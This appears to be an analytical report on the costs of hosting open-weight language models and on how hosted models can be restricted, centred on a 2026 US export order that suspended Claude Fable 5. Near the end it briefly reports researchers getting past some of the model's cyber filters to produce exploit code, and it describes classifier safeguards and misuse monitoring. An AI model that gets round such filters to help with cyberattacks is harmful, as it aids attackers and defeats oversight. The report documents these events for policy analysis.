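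For one user, this design is fast but wasteful. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind the widely used open-source serving program vLLM, reports 118 tokens a second per user on 16 Nvidia chips, or up to 370 with speculative decoding. If each chip cost $2 an hour, a user with the machine to themselves would pay about $75 per million tokens at the lower speed and $24 at the higher. Both are well above the $15 Moonshot charges, and $2 is probably too low, since these chips must have more memory than an 80 GB H100 to hold the model.

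Sharing the machine helps less with K3 than with a dense model, because different users' tokens go to different experts. Each K3 token uses 1/56 of the experts. If the router chose experts at random, the chips would have to read a fraction 1 − (1 − 1/56)^*b* of them to serve *b* users, by a formula that Erdil gives. The table shows this fraction and the average number of users who share each expert that the chips read.

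| Users at once | Share of experts read | Users sharing each expert read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1 |
| 64 | 68% | 1.7 |
| 256 | 99% | 4.6 |
| 3,584 | 100% | 64 |

With 64 users, the chips read two-thirds of the experts, mostly for one or two users each. It takes about 3,600 users for each expert to be shared by 64 on average, as all the weights of the dense model are with only 64 users. The parts of K3 outside the experts are shared by every user, which reduces the difference. A rough calculation from the published dimensions, ignoring context, suggests that going from one user to 64 cuts the data read per token about eightfold for K3, compared with 64-fold for a dense model. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights per token.

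*Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, by the hosting company Atlas Cloud, reproduces DeepSeek's unusually detailed published account of how it serves V3 and the related R1. For decoding, DeepSeek joins 18 servers into one unit with 144 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Each chip holds only two of the experts that the router chooses among, plus one that every token uses. Over 24 hours in February 2025, a server generated an average of 14,800 tokens a second, while each user received 20 to 22. That works out to about 700 users per server and nearly 13,000 per unit. Each token uses 8 of 256 experts, so an expert had roughly 400 tokens to process at each step. It processed them about 200 at a time, because DeepSeek splits every batch in two so that one half can be calculated while the other travels between chips.

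Spreading a model over more chips also makes each chip more productive. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) calculates that a chip running K3 holds 112 complete experts per layer when the model is spread over eight chips, but only 28 when it is spread over 32. The memory this frees can hold more users' context, which allows larger batches. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports a test of this effect by the team behind SGLang, another free serving program. On 72 chips, each server decoded 5.2 times as many tokens a second as in an older arrangement that ran separate copies of the model on groups of 16. The team attributes the gain largely to batches four times as large.

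The chips have to be close together because they exchange results constantly. When several chips share the work within each layer, Erdil counts four exchanges per layer, or 320 per token for an 80-layer model. Inside a server, each exchange takes about seven microseconds, so together they add about two milliseconds per token. Over home internet connections with a delay of 10 milliseconds, they would add more than three seconds. Volunteers could instead each hold a run of consecutive layers, which requires only one handover per computer. But the computers would then work in turn, so adding more of them would not make the model faster for a single user. Even in a data centre, Erdil gives a bandwidth of 50 GB a second between servers, compared with 450 GB a second between H100s in the same server.

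The cloud company Hyperstack explains that Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more closely connected chips because of such links. The model can run on fewer, and NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* lists configurations with one copy on 32 H200s or 16 of the newer GB200s.

### Keeping the machines busy

A host pays for its machines whether or not anyone is using them. Its cost per token is therefore

cost per token = hourly cost ÷ (tokens per hour at full load × utilisation)

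where utilisation is the share of the full-load output that customers actually use. At full load, the two-chip machine produces about 10 million tokens an hour at 40 cents per million. At 50% utilisation they cost 79 cents, and at 10% they cost $4. The lone user at $12 has a utilisation of 3.4%, and that assumes the machine writes without a pause. Someone who generates text for one hour a day but rents the machine around the clock pays about $284 per million.

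Serving customers in different time zones can raise utilisation. Suppose an office keeps the machine fully busy for eight hours each weekday and leaves it idle otherwise. Utilisation is 24%, and a million tokens cost $1.67. If three such offices, eight hours apart, share the machine, utilisation rises to 71% and the cost falls to 56 cents. The remaining idle time is at weekends.

Pooling also makes total demand more predictable. If 100 people each use a model 10% of the time, at independent times, ten are active on average, but the host needs capacity for about 19 if it wants to turn almost nobody away. With 10,000 people, the average is 1,000 and the host needs capacity for about 1,090, so utilisation rises from 53% to 92%. Further growth can raise utilisation only a little more. This calculation probably overstates the larger host's advantage, because real customers tend to be busy at the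 same hours.

DeepSeek uses all available servers to answer requests during the day and moves some of them to research and training at night, when demand is lower. It used 278 servers for inference at the peak and 226.75 on average, or 82% of the peak. At $2 per chip-hour, the average comes to $87,072 a day. Keeping all 278 servers on inference around the clock would have cost about $107,000 a day.

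At the published rates, generating 168 billion output tokens in a day takes about 131 servers and reading 608 billion input tokens takes about 95, which together match the reported average. This isn't an independent check, since DeepSeek may have calculated the rates from the totals. The whole bill, including the cost of reading the prompts, comes to 52 cents per million output tokens.

DeepSeek calculated that it would have made a profit of 545% over this cost if every token had sold at R1's price, which was $2.19 per million for output. It said its real income was much lower because V3 was cheaper, the app and website were free, and customers got a discount at night. The cost covers only the notional rent of the chips, not training or salaries. The account is therefore good evidence of the cost of serving, but gives little indication of whether DeepSeek makes money.

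### How large does a host need to be?

A host much smaller than DeepSeek can achieve most of its efficiency. The SGLang team ran its tests on 96 H100s at Atlas Cloud, using only public software. In decoding, each server of eight chips produced about 22,300 tokens a second for prompts of 2,000 tokens, at an estimated cost of 20 cents per million output tokens. With longer prompts and a simulated version of DeepSeek's speculative decoding, decoding throughput was 6.6% lower than in DeepSeek's published profile. Prefill throughput was within 5.6% of the profile, assuming the work was spread perfectly evenly over the chips.

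At $2 per chip-hour, 96 chips cost about $4,600 a day, which many companies could afford. Finding enough customers is harder. Nine servers decoding at the measured rate would produce about 17 billion output tokens a day, or about 80 billion tokens of total traffic with DeepSeek's mix of input and output. That is far more than most organisations need for themselves, but modest for an inference provider, since Fireworks claims 500 times as much.

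These tests measured each phase's throughput separately at full load, as if the other phase had unlimited machines. They did not measure how busy a mid-sized host could keep its chips. A host with DeepSeek's throughput but 50% utilisation would pay about 1.6 times as much per token as one at 82%. That is a disadvantage when customers can switch so easily, but it is small compared with the thirtyfold difference between serving one user and serving 64. A host that rents its machines by the hour can also give some back at night.

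Large hosts gain less from serving software than they might, because so much of it is public. In December 2025, the vLLM team reported 2,200 tokens a second per H200 chip for DeepSeek's models, using software that any host can download. Knowing which software to use still matters, at least for a while. DeepSeek V4 ran badly on AMD's chips when it came out in 2026, and SemiAnalysis reports that AMD's engineers raised its performance more than a hundredfold in 26 days. A host that bought AMD chips for the launch would have had very high costs in the first weeks, then received the improvements for free.

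Some advantages do grow with a host's size. In the coding-agent sessions that SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* replays, the host takes most of each request from its cache instead of processing it again. Costs then depend on how many conversations the host can store and whether it can send each request to a machine that already holds its conversation. Large buyers may also pay less for chips, and a company like DeepSeek has its own research to run at night. These advantages could let a large host undercut a mid-sized one, but the available measurements don't suggest they matter nearly as much as batching.

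The economics of serving thus explain why large models run in large shared installations, but not why so few companies own those installations. Batching makes it efficient for a group of perhaps a hundred chips to serve thousands of users at once. Fifty companies with one such group each could do this about as efficiently as one company with fifty. Closed models have few hosts because their developers choose who may have the weights. The leading open-weight model has dozens of hosts, as one would expect from these costs. Where a few companies still dominate, the causes must be mostly other factors, such as the expense of training a model, the capital needed to build data centres, or customers' habits.

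Small models are different because they fit on a single consumer graphics card. Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* that hardware for a small model can pay for itself within months, while hardware for the largest models can take years.

Efficient hosts have few idle machines, so if a government shut down a much larger competitor, they couldn't immediately take over its traffic. A host at 80% utilisation can serve only a quarter more than it already does. It may be able to fit more users on each machine, but each user then gets a slower service. In the two-chip example, going from 16 users to 64 more than doubles total output but cuts each user's speed from 74 to 44 tokens a second. After that, the host has to find more chips. Closing the dominant host of an open-weight model would therefore make the model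 slower and more expensive while the remaining hosts added machines.

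## Who runs models on their own machines, and when does it pay?

A customer who loses access to one host, or finds the others too slow, can run an open-weight model on their own hardware. Many people and companies already do, though nobody knows how many. Whether they save money depends on how busy they keep the hardware and on which hosted model they would otherwise pay for.

### What a download counts

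Most claims about the spread of open-weight models rest on download counts. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports Alibaba's announcement that its Qwen models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, or about 500 million a month. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* gives Qwen roughly 2 billion over seven months, or under 300 million a month. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 154 million in February. Its count covers only about 1,500 general language models on Hugging Face, while Alibaba may have included other sites.

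These download counts can rise without anyone downloading a model. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts every request for certain files, by default a small settings file, including requests for a file's details that transfer none of its contents. Hugging Face's public figures also include repeat downloads by the same user. Lambert and Brand warn that automated test systems, which may fetch a model again each time a programmer changes some code, inflate the numbers, especially for small models.

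The download count can also greatly understate use. A company that downloads a model once and keeps a copy adds one to the total, however much it uses the model. In *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, Knoop and Holtmann (2026) measured more than 4,400 tokens a second from a machine with two gaming graphics cards running a small Qwen model. Running all day at that rate, the machine would generate 380 million tokens, enough for nearly 1.5 million answers of the length they tested.

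Lambert and Brand think downloads are still a fair guide to trends, because other measures of use move with them. Meta's Llama models fit that pattern less well. By January 2026, no Llama model was among the ten most-used open models on OpenRouter, yet Llama's download count rose by about 152 million in the six months to the end of February. Either people were running Llama somewhere else, possibly on their own machines, or test systems were still downloading it.

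Many downloads are not of chatbots. The small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, according to theCUBE Research. It turns passages of text into lists of numbers so that a search program can compare their meanings, but it cannot write an answer. Among models whose size is known, those with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all-time downloads, and those with more than 100 billion account for about 1%. Even among the language models that Lambert and Brand track, those with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three-quarters of downloads.

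Another common measure is the number of derivatives, which are models made by altering an existing one. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's August count of 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, with 180 to 210 new ones a day. Alibaba claims more than 300,000. Making a derivative takes more effort than downloading a file, but its maker may never use it again. In spring, Hugging Face (2026) reported that about half of the models it hosts had fewer than 200 downloads, and theCUBE Research later put the share at 85.6%.

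Derivatives are weak evidence of self-hosting in particular. In a table on Hugging Face from June, 70% of Qwen's derivatives were adapters, small files of extra weights that change how a model behaves. Only 7% were compressed copies, the kind most useful on a laptop. Adapters can also run on a hosting company's servers. Constellation Research reports that Fireworks, an inference provider, says more than 95% of its traffic goes to models specialised on customers' own data.

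### Local use that nobody records

Free programs such as Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp let people run a model on a computer without a host. Interest in them is growing quickly. According to theCUBE Research, the number of repositories with models in GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp uses, grew by 464%, compared with about 16% for those tied to two older libraries. In June 2026, Hugging Face (2026) added a filter that shows visitors only the models that will run on their chip. Lambert and Brand exclude GGUF copies from their count of derivatives because people upload so many versions of the same small models. That makes sense for comparing developers, but it leaves out some of the best evidence of local use.

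OpenRouter's 2025 study found that models with fewer than 15 billion weights were losing share on its gateway. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a post from the software company Mozilla.ai, objects that people can run these models on ordinary computers for translation, summaries or private documents, and a gateway has no record of that use. The objection is sound, and the falling share could even mean that users had moved small models onto their own machines. But Mozilla.ai gives no figure for local use and says only that it is "highly probable" that small models are widespread. It also promotes its own product for tracking such use.

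Some people run local models without having chosen to install one. Apple ships a small language model with its recent phones, and Google builds one into Android phones and the Chrome browser. These models can answer without sending the prompt to a data centre, which gives users some of the privacy of self-hosting. But users have little control over the model, because the manufacturer chooses it and can replace it through a software update.

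Many people could run models locally and still generate few tokens. Hugging Face had 13 million users in 2025. If all of them ran a local model and each used 20,000 tokens a week, the amount assumed earlier for a ChatGPT user, the total would be 260 billion a week. That is about 0.1% of OpenRouter's traffic in late November. About a hundred of Knoop and Holtmann's two-card machines, running day and night, would generate that many. Most locally generated tokens therefore probably come from a smaller group of companies running automated work.

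Surveys of firms could show how large that group is if they asked where the models run, but the best-known business figures don't make this distinction. Menlo Ventures' estimate of 11% to 13% covers open models regardless of who runs them, and Vercel counts only customers of its own gateway. Constellation Research expects large companies to adopt open-weight models faster than self-hosting, because hosts take care of the machines. This is only a forecast, but the costs also favor using a host.

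### The price to beat

A buyer recovers the cost of a machine by not paying a host. In its simplest form, the calculation is

months to break even = price of the hardware ÷ (monthly bill avoided − monthly electricity)

Pan and colleagues calculated in September 2025 how long a machine running Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights, would take to pay for itself. The machine has 16 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, costs $240,000, and produces 800 tokens a second for eight hours a day, 20 days a month. It would pay for itself in 8.7 months if it replaced Claude Opus 4 and in 69.3 months if it replaced GPT-5.

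Several of the assumptions are doubtful. The study assumes the machine runs eight hours a day on 20 days a month, which is 160 hours, but its monthly total of 506.9 million tokens would take 176 hours at 800 tokens a second. It also assumes the machine is fully busy in all of those hours. Pan and colleagues assume two output tokens for every input token, whereas DeepSeek's servers processed 3.6 input tokens for every output token. With DeepSeek's mix, the same number of tokens from GPT-5 would cost 56% less. But the local machine would also process more than 800 tokens a second with that mix, because it reads prompts much faster than it writes answers.

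Pan and colleagues did not test the rate of 800 tokens a second themselves, and it is low for a shared machine. Two of DeepSeek's servers, with 16 newer chips between them, generated about 29,600 tokens a second with a model of similar design, though they were part of a much larger installation. On 16 A100s, K2's weights take up about 1,000 of the 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which leaves little room for users' conversations.

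Which hosted service the machine is compared with matters more than any of this. Someone who is content with K2 can buy access to it from a host instead of buying a $240,000 machine or paying for GPT-5. In 2025, Moonshot sold K2 for about 60 cents per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. At the study's 800 tokens a second and 160 hours a month, the same usage would cost $860 a month from Moonshot. The machine uses $154 of electricity a month, so it saves about $706 a month and takes 28 years to pay for itself.

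The table shows how that changes if the owner has more work for the machine. The rate of 8,000 tokens a second is an assumption. It is about a quarter of DeepSeek's rate, and these chips may not be able to reach it.

| Tokens a second | Hours a month | Tokens a month | Time to break even with Moonshot's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 160 | 0.46 billion | 28 years |
| 800 | 730 (all day, every day) | 2.1 billion | 6 years |
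| 8,000 | 160 | 4.6 billion | 2.4 years |
| 8,000 | 730 | 21 billion | 6 months |

Pan and colleagues recommend running large models in-house for companies that process more than 50 million tokens a month, but the prices in their paper don't support a threshold that low. A company processing 50 million tokens would pay about $354 a month to use GPT-5, so a machine to run a large model in-house would take more than 50 years to pay for itself, even if electricity were free.

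The study also leaves out the cost of staff, which its conclusion leaves for later work. Somebody has to replace failed parts, update the software and deal with outages. In the first row of the table, about seven hours of this work a month would use up the whole saving if an engineer cost $100 an hour. A hosting company spreads the work over all its customers.

A company with far more traffic can save a lot of money by hosting its own models. In *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the customer-support assistant at Airbnb, where they work. It uses two Qwen models on self-hosted machines. The larger one, with 235 billion weights, decides how to handle a request, and the smaller one writes the reply. They estimate the cost at roughly $200,000 a year, compared with $6 million for a closed model's API. Red Hat (2026) cites Airbnb's chief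 executive, Brian Chesky, as saying that the company uses Qwen because it is faster and cheaper than OpenAI's models.

Zhao and colleagues don't name the API behind the thirtyfold difference, but they give figures that can be used to redo the estimate. The larger model reads about 8,000 tokens and writes 200 each time the system calls it, which happens up to three times for each of roughly 10 million customer messages a year. That is at most 240 billion tokens of input and 6 billion of output a year. At the prices in Pan and colleagues' study, those tokens would cost about $4 million with Claude Opus 4 and $360,000 with GPT-5. The smaller model's tokens would add something to both totals, and the number of messages is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

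On the same figures, $200,000 comes to about 81 cents per million tokens. DeepSeek sells input on its own service for as little as 15 cents per million, and nearly all of Airbnb's tokens are input. A host selling an open-weight model near that price might have been cheaper than Airbnb's own machines. If the true number of messages were five times as high, the two options would cost about the same. The case is good evidence that a large company can save money by leaving an expensive closed model, but not that it must own the machines to do so.

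The $200,000 also excludes engineers, the cost of adapting the models and a share of Airbnb's general computing platform. Zhao and colleagues argue that labour costs would not close a tenfold gap. The gap would stay tenfold only if all the excluded costs came to less than $400,000 a year, which might pay for one or two engineers in San Francisco. A much bigger team would still leave a large saving against $6 million, but none against $360,000.

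### How much work fills a graphics card?

Small models need much less equipment. Knoop and Holtmann tested four of them, with 8 to 27 billion weights, on Nvidia's gaming cards. They compressed most of the weights to about four bits each, which generally lowered scores on standard tests by two to four percentage points. The best card, the RTX 5090, has 32 gigabytes of memory and costs about $2,000. For short conversations, electricity cost between 0.1 and 0.5 cents per million tokens.

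The study compared this with GPT-5 nano, the cheapest OpenAI model it included, at an average of 23 cents per million tokens. At 30 million tokens a day, the card pays for itself in 292 days. At 1 million a day, it takes 8,772 days, or 24 years. These figures count only the price of the card, so a buyer who also needs a computer would take longer to break even.

Knoop and Holtmann describe 30 million tokens a day as moderate use for a small team or department. That is far too high for people typing questions, because at 20,000 tokens a week each, it would take more than 10,000 people to use that many. A small team could reach it with automated work, such as agents or a program that reads every incoming document. So could a company that uses a model to answer customers on its website all day.

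Long prompts also limit how much text a card can generate. With prompts of about 8,000 tokens, the RTX 5090 generated a total of 411 tokens a second for eight users, so 30 million tokens would take it 20 hours. Each doubling of the prompt length roughly halved the speed. Based on its power use with 32,000-token prompts, the card could generate about 8 million tokens a day, far short of the 30 million in the calculation. A $500 card pays for itself in 73 days in theory, but users with 8,000-token prompts waited nearly 10 seconds for the first word, compared with less than half a second on the RTX 5090.

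Someone who already owns a suitable graphics card only has to pay for electricity. If the card draws 350 watts and writes 100 tokens a second for one person, a million tokens take just under one kilowatt-hour. That costs 12 cents at the study's American electricity price and 39 cents at its German price of roughly 40 cents per kilowatt-hour. An American gamer can therefore run a local model for less than GPT-5 nano costs, while a German gamer may pay more. Both amounts are so small that most people probably choose based on convenience.

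Whether buying hardware saves money depends on the same two conditions. The buyer needs a local model that does the work well enough, and enough steady work to keep the machine busy, since one user gets little of the saving from batching. Knoop and Holtmann calculate that an RTX 5090 running an 8-billion-weight model pays for itself in four days if it replaces Claude Opus 4.5, but few people who pay for Opus could use a model that small instead.

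Airbnb met both conditions. It required at least 90% of the assistant's answers to be correct. On a synthetic test set, the smaller Qwen model scored 92.1% and GPT-4.1 scored 94.4%. Claude Opus 4 scored slightly higher, but one in ten of its requests took longer than 17.8 seconds, and Airbnb allows 10 seconds for the whole reply. A company with a fixed standard and a narrow task has little reason to pay for the last two points, though they may be worth the price to a programmer whose agent must find an obscure fault in a large program.

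### Reasons other than price

Some users will pay more to run a model themselves because they don't want to send their data to anyone else. Knoop and Holtmann mention firms bound by European data-protection law or by American rules on medical records. A host's contractual promise to keep no data may satisfy a regulator, but the customer still has to trust the host to honour it. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* gives another motive, the ability to inspect and modify a model. The Initiative, which campaigns for open software, gives no figures for how many users act on these reasons.

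Self-hosting also protects users from a supplier's decisions. In the summer of 2026, Rai notes, a government ban briefly cut off customers outside the United States from Claude Fable 5. A company running Qwen on its own servers would not have been affected. It would still need chips and software, and theCUBE Research warns that dependence may simply shift from the model's developer to the suppliers of these. Those suppliers can refuse the next sale or update, but they can't easily stop a model that is already running.

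Airbnb wanted to change the model itself, so Zhao and colleagues retrained it to follow company policy. They report that retraining and self-hosting together raised correctness from 82.5% to 93%. They could also tune the servers for their own traffic, which cut the larger model's response time for the slowest tenth of requests from 3.87 seconds or more to 2.24, and cut the number of chips by about a third. Some hosts offer retraining too, but control over every layer of the service is harder to buy. That control matters most to companies large enough to employ people who can use it.

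Other users want to escape a provider's rules, as Hugging Face's staff did when they analysed the attack on their systems. Someone with a harmful purpose only needs to be able to afford the machine, even if it never breaks even, and a great many people can afford a $2,000 card. How much harm they could do depends partly on how capable a model the card can run.

### What fits on one consumer machine?

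In Pan and colleagues' study, Qwen3-30B, a 2025 model that fits on a single RTX 5090, scored 70.7% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 70.1% for Claude Opus 4 and 85.4% for GPT-5. It beat both on one programming test but trailed both on a test of general knowledge. On science questions like these, a model running on a gaming card could match an expensive closed model of the same year, though not the best one.

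The research organisation Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in August 2025, estimating that the best models able to run on one top gaming graphics card matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. If that lag has held, a card bought at the end of 2026 can run a model as good as the frontier models from around the start of that year. But developers can train small models to do well on popular tests, so the lag in everyday work may be longer.

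The models have changed since then. In tests from July 2026, the Japanese technology company Classmethod (2026) chose Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the best general-purpose model for local use and measured 108.3 tokens a second with speculative decoding. The model is a mixture of experts with 35 billion weights, which take up about 17.5 gigabytes at four bits per weight. It is fast even for a single user because the card reads only about 3 billion of those weights for each token.

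The largest open-weight models have grown much further beyond what one graphics card can hold. Kimi K3's weights alone would fill the memory of 50 RTX 5090s, and conversations would need more. According to theCUBE Research, the largest Chinese release in each of the first seven months of 2026 had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion weights. Even the smallest of these would need 12 RTX 5090s at four bits per weight. Someone with one card can therefore run only models that are weaker than the best open-weight ones, which in turn are weaker than the best closed ones.

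The gap is probably widest when agents work on long tasks, because their context must hold a growing history of files, commands and results. Knoop and Holtmann ran OpenAI's small open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, on an RTX 5090 with increasingly long prompts. Its total output fell from as much as 424 tokens a second at 8,000 tokens of context to 203 at 16,000 and 100 at 32,000. At 64,000, the model no longer fitted on one card, and two cards produced 40 tokens a second in total.

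## What can be restricted when a model is hosted?

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so customers cannot run the model themselves, however much hardware they own. In June 2026, the United States government used this dependence on the developer to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's models. Within hours, no customer in any country, including the United States, could use either model.

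### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

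Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way round some of Fable 5's filters, and the government learned of their report. According to David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and the company refused (relayed in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

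At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, requiring it to get a government licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States without permanent residence, including some of Anthropic's staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

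Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the order, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that later represented a customer suing over the order. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. Its older models stayed available.

On 26 June, Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). He lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

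*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes Lutnick's terms. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic also promised government testers computing power for their research and earlier access to its most advanced models.

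### The disputed reason

In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter described no particular fault in the models. Anthropic believed the Amazon report was the real cause.

Sacks described the fault as serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic gave a much milder account, in which the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to other models and named eight that could also do it, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7.

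Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. But officials defended the order without describing their evidence. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He referred questions about the analysis to the department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic reports that the center tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Without the center's own findings, outsiders can't tell whether the order was justified.

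The government's relations with Anthropic were already bad. In February, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities. This is hard to explain if officials were worried only about what the model could do, though it doesn't prove that they were retaliating against the company.

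### Is an answer an export?

Commerce never published its order. Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it on 16 June, as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts. It was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. These letters take effect at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a regulation. Commerce had already used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

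Lutnick relied on two provisions. One lets Commerce require a licence where an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The other, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply these provisions to every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose. But the law firm accepts that the models' reported abilities give some factual basis for the worry about foreign intelligence services.

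It is also unclear whether someone who sends a prompt and gets an answer has received an export. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But the user of a hosted model never receives the weights. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and Mayer Brown found those opinions still on the BIS website. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests its supporters thought existing law didn't cover it.

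Commerce could answer that some of the model's replies are themselves controlled technology, because they contain information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein finds this arguable. He adds that, to justify blocking every reply to every foreigner, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were inadequate, which was the point in dispute. The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick's letter named the models and did not mention individual replies.

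Another possible defence rests on distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk and training another model on them. If enough answers let a rival copy the model, then access may amount to slowly handing over the technology. The Harvard essay compares this with compiled software. An engineer can, with a lot of work, reconstruct a program's source code from the compiled version, but the export rules don't treat showing the compiled version to a foreigner as an export.

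No court ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case after access returned, as its lawyers note in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Commerce can therefore send another such letter without knowing whether a judge would uphold it. A provider that has 90 minutes to respond and could face criminal penalties will probably comply before contesting the letter.

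### A fast withdrawal and a failed exclusion

Of the four abilities that make up control, withdrawal worked best. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and it cut off access for all of them within hours. Customers using the model through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's clouds lost it too. None of these users had a copy to fall back on. The government wrote to one company and didn't need to find the users or ask any other country for help.

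Lutnick's order, however, was meant to exclude non-Americans while Americans kept access to the models. Anthropic couldn't arrange that, because a payment card or network address may suggest where a customer is but doesn't establish citizenship.

Asking every account holder for a passport would have solved only part of the problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that companies build hosted models into their own products, internal tools and automated agents. The provider receives these requests under the company's key and may know nothing about the person who caused them. Each company would also have had to check its own users and staff.

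The partial return of Mythos 5 was much easier to manage because Anthropic only had to limit access to organisations on a government-approved list. Lutnick also exempted the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, which removed the part of the order that had been impossible to carry out. A host can limit access to a hundred known organisations far more reliably than it can exclude one category of people from a public service.

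Because exclusion failed, the order also hurt people the government had no reason to cut off. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that allied countries lost some of their cyber capabilities. Rozenshtein observes that the rule on foreign employees could have denied access to some of the researchers Anthropic needed to repair the model.

### Where the customers went

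Public figures don't show which models people used instead of Fable 5 in those eighteen days. The simplest replacement was Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic still offered. Anthropic kept its large share of spending on Vercel's gateway in June, so customers there don't seem to have left. But Fable 5 had been on sale for less than four days before the ban, so there can't have been much spending on it to lose.

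When the model returned, its daily volume on the gateway recovered almost exactly to its level before the ban. It accounted for 13.2% of the gateway's spending in July, second only to Opus 4.8. Nine in ten teams that used it that month had never used it before. Vercel concludes that the work came back from different customers.

The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a team counted as an earlier user only if it adopted Fable 5 in the model's first four days, while newcomers had all of July. If 100 teams used the model in June, all of them returned in July, and 900 others tried it that month, nine in ten of July's teams would be new even though no customer had left.

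The volume of use is more informative. If the early teams had all come back and used the model as heavily as before, the newcomers should have pushed the total above its old level. Some of the early teams therefore probably used it less or stopped using it. This may have little to do with the ban, since teams often try a new model heavily in its first days and then settle on something cheaper. The episode suggests that demand for a leading model survives a short suspension, but it gives little idea of what customers would do if they expected the model to remain unavailable.

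### Watching the users

A host can monitor traffic for misuse and close the accounts responsible. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that had used Claude, and said it had banned the accounts involved. Finding misuse often requires looking at many requests together, because a single request to explain a program or test a password may be innocent.

Anthropic extended its monitoring for Fable 5 by requiring that customers' data be available for 30 days, and AWS applies the same condition on its own cloud. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic concedes that the policy has real drawbacks with customers, but says it needs the records to study attempts to get around its filters and to shut down any that succeed.

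Anthropic has agreed to report malicious activity to the government, so those records, which customers let it keep for another purpose, can now lead to an official investigation. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, argues that rules about who may use a model, and for what, push providers into judging their customers' intentions. A more selective restriction also requires a provider to know more about all its customers. To exclude only foreigners, Anthropic would have had to establish the nationality of its American customers too.

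### Changing what the model will do

Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 is a well-documented case of a host changing a model that people already use. Part of the model's protection comes from classifiers, smaller AI systems that check the conversation and block it if it appears to be about a dangerous task. At launch, Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so someone who got slightly past the filter would still be asking for something harmless.

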